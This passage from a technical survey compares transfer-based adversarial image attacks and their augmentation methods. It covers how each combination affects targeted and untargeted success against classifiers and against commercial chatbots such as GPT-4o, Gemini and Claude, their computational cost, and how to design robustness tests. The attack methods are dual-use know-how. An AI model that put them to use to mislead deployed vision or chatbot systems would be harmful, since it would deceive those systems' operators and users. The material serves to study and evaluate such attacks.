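The methods use the same number of views, so the differences in their results come from the transformations. ODI triples DI's average success rate, though rendering more than doubles the time per image. The paper's headline gain, from 28.3% to 47.0%, is measured against the best earlier combination for each surrogate and uses ODI plus variance tuning, which computes several gradients per step.

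The gain is largest on Inception-v3, where DI rarely reaches the target, and smaller on DenseNet-121, where it usually does. Against adversarially trained victims, ODI without variance tuning never exceeds 1.7% success. More variety doesn't always help. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding a cup, a T-shirt and a ball to the three objects lowers success on every ordinary victim.

Later work improved on ODI with less computation. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) runs the surrogate on both the whole image and a local part of it at each step, and reports an average gain of 6 points over ODI.

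These experiments show that the choice of augmentation matters a great deal for targeted attacks, but not that it matters more for them than for untargeted ones, because there are no untargeted results here for ODI or RDI under the same settings.

### Does the Scissors Effect survive a target?

Jiang and Chen come closest to a matched comparison. Their appendix reports a targeted test with randomly assigned labels. It uses the same two surrogates as their main untargeted experiment and two of the same victims. Both experiments used 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The success rates below are percentages, first without DI and then with it. Each odds ratio is the factor by which DI multiplies the odds of success.

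| Surrogate | Victim | Targeted | Odds ratio | Untargeted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Swin | 0.2 → 0.7 | 3.5 | 40.9 → 54.1 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary | Inception-v3 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2.0 | 51.9 → 66.5 | 1.8 |
| Adversarially trained | Swin | 2.7 → 1.8 | 0.7 | 68.6 → 55.5 | 0.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Inception-v3 | 5.2 → 3.6 | 0.7 | 86.0 → 80.9 | 0.7 |

In all four cases, DI's effect has the same direction with and without a target. It helps the ordinary surrogate and hurts the adversarially trained one. The targeted effects look negligible in percentage points and dramatic as ratios, but the targeted and untargeted odds ratios are close in three of the four cases. The exception, 3.5 against 1.7, depends on a rise from about two images to seven.

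Jiang and Chen conclude that the effect is independent of the attack's objective, but the rates are too low to support that conclusion. The paper's default is ten steps, and if the targeted test used that default, it stopped long before a targeted attack normally converges. A run of 300 steps with the logit loss would be much more informative.

The choice of surrogate again mattered more than DI. Attacks made on the adversarially trained surrogate without DI reached the target about four times as often as attacks made on the ordinary surrogate with DI.

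### Three meanings of "targeted"

Papers on chatbots use "targeted" for three different goals: matching a target image $x_{\text{tgt}}$, matching a target caption $c$, and making the model write a given word. The third requires running the surrogate's language model, as Cheng and colleagues did. The first two need only the surrogate's image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$:

$$J_{\text{image}} = 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$
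$$J_{\text{caption}} = 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta), g(c)\big)$$

The attacker minimises the loss in each case. AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that later papers use as a baseline, has an image-matching version and a caption-matching version.

Attack goals also differ in how precisely they specify the output. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), on speech recognition, proposes that attacks with more precisely specified targets transfer worse. An attack on a ten-category image classifier picks one of ten labels, while even a five-word transcript is one of roughly $10^{26}$ possibilities. Image and caption matching are less precise goals than they appear, because a judge usually accepts any description with the right main objects. Single-word targets also vary in difficulty, as the attacks aiming for "cat" and "unknown" showed.

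*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025) scores these outcomes separately. A reply gets 0 if it still resembles the original, 0.5 if it fits neither the original nor the target, and 1 if it fits the target. In one case, the attacker wanted the model to describe a photo of a rooster as a crowded horse-drawn trolley on a track. The model instead described a small bus on a street, which scored 0.5 because it matched neither the rooster nor the trolley.

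### What the chatbot ablations leave out

None of the available ablations of these attacks compares results with and without augmentation. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang and colleagues start from plain caption matching and add terms to the loss. On LLaVA, using five generated pictures of the target as extra goals raised targeted success from 27.6% to 66.1%, and matching the encoder's intermediate features instead raised it to 92.9%. The extra pictures augment the goal, but the attacked image is not transformed.

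The same paper reports results for both versions of AttackVLM, which have different goals and use no augmentation. Image matching reached the target more often than caption matching on all six open models.

*Chain of Attack* blends the two goals, with a weight that sets how much the image and the caption each count. Its supplement varies this weight, the loss margins, the perturbation budget and the number of steps. An even blend worked best on LLaVA-7B, but the scores in that row exactly match those listed for GPT-4o under all five text encoders, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. In the step experiment, similarity to the target caption on UniDiffuser, an open image-text model, rose from 40.2 for clean images to 61.8 after 10 steps and 75.2 after 100, so a long run helps here too.

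### The nearest thing to a test

Wang and colleagues compare plain image matching with M-Attack, which matches random crops, on commercial chatbots. They say they used three CLIP encoders as surrogates for these tests. If the plain attack used all three, the crops are the main difference. The table shows how many of 100 images fooled each chatbot and how many reached the target, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps. Images that reached the target are included in both counts.

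| Chatbot | Plain, fooled | Plain, target | M-Attack, fooled | M-Attack, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 9 | 0 | 79 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 52 | 7 |

Without crops, the targeted attack never reaches the target on any of the three chatbots. In percentage points, crops add more to fooling than to hitting the target, but they may well have helped the targeted goal more when measured in odds. On GPT-4o, they multiply the odds of fooling the chatbot by about 41. If they did the same for the odds of reaching the target, the attack without crops should have hit about 2 images in 100, and the same calculation gives about 2 for each of the other chatbots. Chance could explain zero hits on one chatbot, but zero on all three is harder to explain by chance, even allowing for the shared images. At 8/255 and 100 steps, M-Attack reached the target on only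 4, 3 and 1 images, too few to support a comparison.

Results on the open chatbots don't settle the question, because it is unclear which baseline BSR should be compared with. On LLaVA-NeXT, BSR fooled the model 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.9% for plain image matching and 33.7% for plain caption matching. BSR improved on image matching only at fooling the model, but it improved on caption matching at both fooling the model and reaching the target, with a larger proportional gain in reaching the target.

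Another argument for augmentation is that the target is fragile. *Chain of Attack* shows examples in which, as noise is added to an attacked image, the captions first mix the target with the original scene and then describe the original. Wang and colleagues measured how several defences affect plain image matching. The figures for LLaVA are in percent.

| Defence | Fooled | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
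| None | 88.0 | 61.0 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 66.2 | 30.3 |
| JPEG compression | 39.4 | 11.4 |
| DiffPure | 18.1 | 2.6 |

JPEG compression leaves 45% of the fooling successes but only 19% of the targeted ones. However, it cuts the odds of both kinds of success to about a tenth of their original value or slightly less, and bit-depth reduction cuts both to just over a quarter. Only DiffPure reduces targeted success noticeably more than fooling. Surviving preprocessing may therefore be no more valuable to targeted attacks in general, except that their success rate has less room to fall before they become useless.

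Cheng and colleagues directly ablated DI for word-forcing and found that it roughly doubled success for one target word on BLIP-2. This result can't be fairly compared with the gain from DI and TI in PIA's untargeted chatbot test, which used a classifier as the surrogate, different victim models, and attacks that were already heavily augmented.

### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would change only the goal and the augmentation, keeping the photographs, surrogates, chatbots, budget and loss-independent settings fixed. The surrogate would have to be an open chatbot with a CLIP-type encoder to support all of the losses. For a target such as "cat", three targeted attacks would push the photo toward a picture of a cat, the caption "a photo of a cat", or a reply containing the word "cat". A fourth, untargeted attack would push the photo away from its own features. Each attack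 would run until its success rate stopped rising, with and without DI, and with and without averaging over many crops.

The researchers should also score every reply the same way, including replies to clean images, by recording whether it still fits the photo, whether it describes a cat, and whether it contains the word. They could then compare the change in odds for each goal on the same images. The victims should include one chatbot that shares the surrogate's encoder and one that doesn't, since augmentation has so far looked much more useful against the latter. At the success rates that plain attacks reach on commercial chatbots, 100 images would be too few, and 1,000 would be a sensible minimum.

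## Which combinations remain useful, and what do they cost?

Most recent attacks combine several augmentations. An attacker can apply them in sequence to the same view, draw a different one for each view, or search for a good combination while the attack runs. Searching gives the highest success rates on classifiers, but it requires about ten times as many gradients, and at least one search-based attack loses its lead when the attacks it is compared with use the same number of gradients. The classifier figures below are for untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 unless noted otherwise.

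### Stacking transformations on one view

The DI-TI-SI stack was the strongest transfer attack of its day, and later papers often use it as a baseline. In the version Wang and He ran, the attacker applies DI to SI's five darkened copies at each step, averages their gradients, blurs the average with TI's 7×7 kernel and passes the result to MI.

Writing $D$ for DI's resizing and $W$ for TI's kernel, the gradient is

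$$\bar{\nabla}_t = W * \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J\big(F(D(x_t/2^i)), y\big)$$

Only SI adds gradient computations, so the full combination needs five per step. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the combination raised MI's success rate from 43.6% to 85.4% on Inception-v4 and from 35.7% to 76.0% on a ResNet-101.

When augmentations are stacked, their distortions add up. When Liu and colleagues tuned FRO, a maximum tilt of 30 degrees worked well on its own, but they had to halve it when stretching came first. Long sequences can ruin an attack, as Yun and colleagues showed with a 26.1% average for augmentations applied in sequence.

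DI and TI are mild enough to combine with almost any other attack. Liang and colleagues added both to newer attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SIA's average success rate over eight models rose from 76.0% to 82.0%, and PIA-Mix's from 85.5% to 87.9%. PIA-Mix gained less partly because it had less room to improve. But SIA also gained more on the four transformer victims, where neither attack is near 100%. The odds of success there rose by a factor of about 1.6 for SIA and 1.3 for PIA-Mix. PIA-Mix already shifts and resizes the whole picture, so DI probably adds less to it than to SIA, which leaves its blocks in place.

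### Drawing each view from a pool

Using a pool of methods avoids combining their distortions, because each view gets only one method. In PIA-Mix, the attacker draws a method from the pool for each of 20 views, with fixed probabilities, and averages the gradients as usual. The default pool contains PIA and SID, which are equally likely to be drawn. Liang and colleagues also tried other pools, always with 20 views. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the eight models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

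| Pool | Probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| PIA | 1 | 82.9 |
| PIA, BSR | 1/2, 1/2 | 83.4 |
| PIA, SIA | 1/2, 1/2 | 83.6 |
| PIA, SID | 1/2, 1/2 | 85.5 |
| PIA, BSR, SIA | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 84.4 |
| SID, BSR, SIA | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 83.5 |
| PIA, SID, BSR, SIA | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 85.2 |

SID alone averages 82.2%, so mixing it with PIA beats either method alone by about three points for the same number of gradients. Adding BSR and SIA gives no further improvement. Removing PIA from the four-method pool lowers the average by 1.7 points, and removing SID lowers it by 0.8. Both methods contribute, PIA more than SID, so Liang and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call PIA the primary driver of the result.

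Yun and colleagues built much larger pools. In these pools, every augmentation produces its own copies at every step, so the number of views grows with the pool. They first tested all 128 combinations of seven items: greyscale, CutOut (which blanks out a rectangle), sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment, Admix, and the DI-TI-SI stack, counted as one item. The best combination used everything except style transfer.

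The full set of 48 augmentations has too many subsets to test, so the combination was found with a genetic search. The search starts with 20 random combinations, favours those that transfer best, crosses them with one another, and randomly adds or removes augmentations. After two generations, it had selected 33 augmentations. The search runs once, before any attack, and the attacker then uses the same combination for every image.

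The next table compares these combinations. Success rates are percentages averaged over several surrogates, and times are for one image with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Views per step | Seconds per image | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-TI-SI | 5 | 0.72 | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| DI-TI-SI and greyscale | 10 | 1.10 | 86.2 | 83.1 |
| DI-TI-SI with variance tuning | 105 | 11.29 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
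| Best of the 128 combinations | 30 | 3.62 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Genetic search, 33 augmentations | 165 | 40.27 | 92.6 | 91.8 |

Greyscale is the bargain here. It beats variance tuning on both groups of victims in about a tenth of the time.

Adding more augmentations usually helped or made no difference, except for style transfer and sharpening. Sharpening slightly weakened the attack when it was the only augmentation added to the DI-TI-SI stack, yet the best of the 128 combinations includes it. This suggests that an augmentation's effect when added alone doesn't reliably predict its effect in combination with others.

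Variety seems to help in itself, apart from the extra views that each new augmentation brought. When Yun and colleagues drew only 30 of the 165 views at each step, transfer stayed roughly the same and the attack ran seven times faster. The smaller combination also uses 30 views but does worse. A benefit from variety doesn't contradict the PIA-Mix result, because BSR, SIA, SID and PIA mostly rearrange or distort the picture's geometry, whereas the larger pool also changes colours, blurs the image and adds effects such as fog and rain.

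The searched combinations have an unfair advantage, because Yun and colleagues chose them by their success against ImageNet models that also appear in the results. Results on other victims were mixed. Against a defended group of CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 33 augmentations succeeded 80.0% of the time and the DI-TI-SI stack 46.7%. On Google Cloud Vision, the 33 augmentations changed the label for 82.1% of images, compared with 81.3% for an older attack that used one view per step and ten times as many steps. Against NRP, a network that cleans its input, the 33 augmentations succeeded only 55.8% of the time, while the DI-TI-SI stack with variance tuning reached 80.0%.

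### Searching during the attack

L2T and OPS choose among many transformations while the attack runs. In outline, an attack of this kind works like this:

1. Start with a list of candidate transformations.
2. Build many combinations of them and apply these to the current image.
3. Average the surrogate's gradients over the resulting views and update the image.
4. Choose combinations again for the next step.

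L2T learns which combinations to use during the attack, separately for each image. Liang and colleagues put OPS in the same category, but Wang and colleagues' description sounds more like very broad sampling that also covers the image's neighbourhood.

The table gives the times Liang and colleagues measured for one image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and average success rates over the eight models. They didn't time the versions with DI and TI.

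| Attack | Views per step | Seconds per image | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 20 | 0.73 | 77.1 |
| PIA | 20 | 0.74 | 82.9 |
| SIA | 20 | 0.82 | 76.0 |
| PIA-Mix | 20 | 0.96 | 85.5 |
| SID | 20 | 1.22 | 82.2 |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 93.2 |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.13 | 90.9 |

Computing gradients takes almost all of the time. PIA takes about 3.7 milliseconds per gradient and OPS about 3.2, so OPS is slow only because it computes so many. Adding PIA to the candidates raised OPS to 94.2% and L2T to 92.1%, and added less than a tenth of a second per image.

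For classifiers, even the slow attacks are practical to run. PIA-Mix takes about 16 minutes for 1,000 images, and OPS takes about an hour and three quarters. Differences in running time matter much more when the surrogate is a whole chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' attack took about 24 hours for 300 images with 1,000 steps. If it used one view per step, 20 views per step would take about 20 days, and 200 would take more than six months. Using only a vision encoder as the surrogate avoids much of this computation.

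### Why do unequal numbers of views mislead?

An attack can appear to beat itself if one version uses more views. Suppose a fraction $c$ of a single gradient's squared length is common to all views and the rest is independent from view to view. The cosine between the average of $N$ gradients and the common part is then

$$\cos\theta_N = \sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/N}}$$

With $c = 0.024$, the value from the rough calculation for CLIP crops, the cosine is 0.57 for 20 views and 0.91 for 200. Both versions use the same transformation, but in a table listing only names and success rates, the 200-view version would appear to use a better one.

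When Liu and colleagues compared the methods at 21 views each, OPS averaged 80.7% over all five surrogates, SIA 80.4% and SID 82.4%. OPS trailed SID by 1.7 points here but led it by 11 in Liang and colleagues' results, although the surrogates and victims also differ. Against DiffPure, the generator-based defence, OPS succeeded 88.9% of the time in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but only 31.6% with 21 views and Inception-v3. SIA succeeded about 28% of the time in both.

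Comparing attacks at equal view counts can be unfair in the other direction, since 21 samples may be too few for a method designed around 200. Equal counts also don't mean equal time, because SID takes 65% longer than PIA for the same number of views. The fairest way to compare attacks is to run each one at several view counts and plot its success against the number of gradient computations or time.

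Readers can infer little about a method's settings from its name, as L2T shows. Across seven undefended victim models, L2T leads BSR by about 16 points in Liang and colleagues' tests but by only one point in the benchmark. The benchmark's table doesn't list view counts, so one possible explanation is that it used fewer views for L2T.

The ranking also depends on whether the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong answer or a specific one. In the benchmark's targeted tests, which ran for 300 steps, L2T reached the target 77.6% of the time on the seven undefended victim models, compared with 27.0% for BSR and 23.7% for OPS.

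### More views or more surrogates?

Wang and He tested the DI-TI-SI stack with one surrogate and with four, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of addition. The figures are average success rates in percent against three adversarially trained classifiers. The first column averages over the four surrogates, each used alone.

| Attack | One surrogate | Four surrogates together |
|---|---|---|
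| MI | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| MI with DI-TI-SI | 67.0 | 89.2 |

The stack gives a much larger gain than the three extra surrogates and needs a similar amount of computation, with five gradients per step instead of four. Using both takes 20 gradients per step and gives slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, so neither replaces the other.

Adding surrogates helps less with newer augmentations, but the gain is still large. Liang and colleagues combined ResNet-50 with three other convolutional networks. The table below covers only the four transformer victims, which the attacker did not use as surrogates.

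| Attack | ResNet-50 alone | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| TI | 26.3 | 48.3 |
| DI | 27.9 | 54.0 |
| SIA | 53.1 | 80.4 |
| BSR | 55.4 | 78.8 |
| SID | 65.1 | 85.6 |
| PIA | 66.4 | 86.4 |
| PIA-Mix | 71.5 | 88.1 |

DI with four surrogates does about as well as SIA with one, and needs four gradients per step instead of 20. OPS reaches 86.7% on these victims with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, but needs 200 gradients per step. PIA with four surrogates reaches almost the same rate with 80 gradients per step, assuming each surrogate processes all 20 views. Someone who already uses 20 views will therefore probably gain more from another surrogate than from another 20 views. The table only includes results for one and four surrogates, so we can't tell from it how much the second one adds.

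Using several real surrogates also works better than imitating them with SI's darkened copies of the input. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, four convolutional surrogates without augmentation averaged 54.4% attack success on four transformers, compared with 38.3% for ResNet-50 with SI's five copies. But BSR from ResNet-50 alone reached 77.1% with 20 gradients per step. Strong augmentation can outperform a small ensemble, especially when the ensemble's members are all of one type and the victims are of another.

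### Which combinations have evidence beyond classifiers?

PIA-Mix with DI and TI has been tested directly on chatbots, where it was the strongest combination Liang and colleagues tried. There is good evidence for SIA against retrieval models, particularly in longer runs, and BSR did nearly as well there as the augmentation designed for SADCA. Successful attacks on commercial chatbots usually average over random crops and use several CLIP-type encoders, but no experiment cleanly separates how much each contributes.

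The DI-TI-SI stack is a poor default for attacking chatbots because SI alone lowered attack success on most open chatbots. OPS did worse than plain image matching on open chatbots, though that test probably used surrogates that matched the victims' encoders.

The evidence for L2T, FRO and Yun and colleagues' large pools comes from image classifiers, including Google Cloud Vision. Greyscale seems the best candidate for vision-language models, since it takes little compute and other colour and brightness changes have helped in attacks on chatbots. No comparable evidence supports using 200 views per step against a vision-language model.

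### Designing a robustness test

A useful test starts with MI alone and MI with DI as baselines for measuring what a more elaborate attack adds. The next attack to include is a pool of PIA and SID with 20 views, with and without DI and TI. The surrogates should come from at least two families, which for a chatbot or retrieval model means a CLIP-type encoder and one trained in another way. If a surrogate is adversarially trained, the tester should also run the attack with DI off.

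The most informative ablation would fix the number of gradients per step. With 20, the tester could use 20 views on one surrogate or five on each of four, and compare both with a single view on each surrogate. Changing the pool without changing the number of gradients would then show whether variety matters for this victim. For retrieval models, the captions should stay the same throughout.

A search for a good combination needs images and victim models separate from those used in the final test. Otherwise the tester will choose a combination that happens to suit the test set and report its success there as if it were typical.

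The report should give the following for each attack:

- the goal, the perturbation budget and the victim's error rate on clean images
- steps, views per step, surrogates, and total gradients per image
- seconds per image and the hardware
- results for each victim separately, with the number of images

Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the attacked images as ordinary files before testing them, because some studies test unrounded pixel values that such files can't store. PNG is the better choice for the main test, with JPEG compression tested separately.

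For a worst-case estimate, the tester can count an image as vulnerable if any of the attacks fools the victim model. Adding attacks can only raise this count, so two models are comparable only if the tester uses the same attacks on both. Because a chatbot's answers can vary between repeated queries, the tester should also run a control by asking about each clean image as many times as there are attacks and counting the images that get at least one wrong answer.
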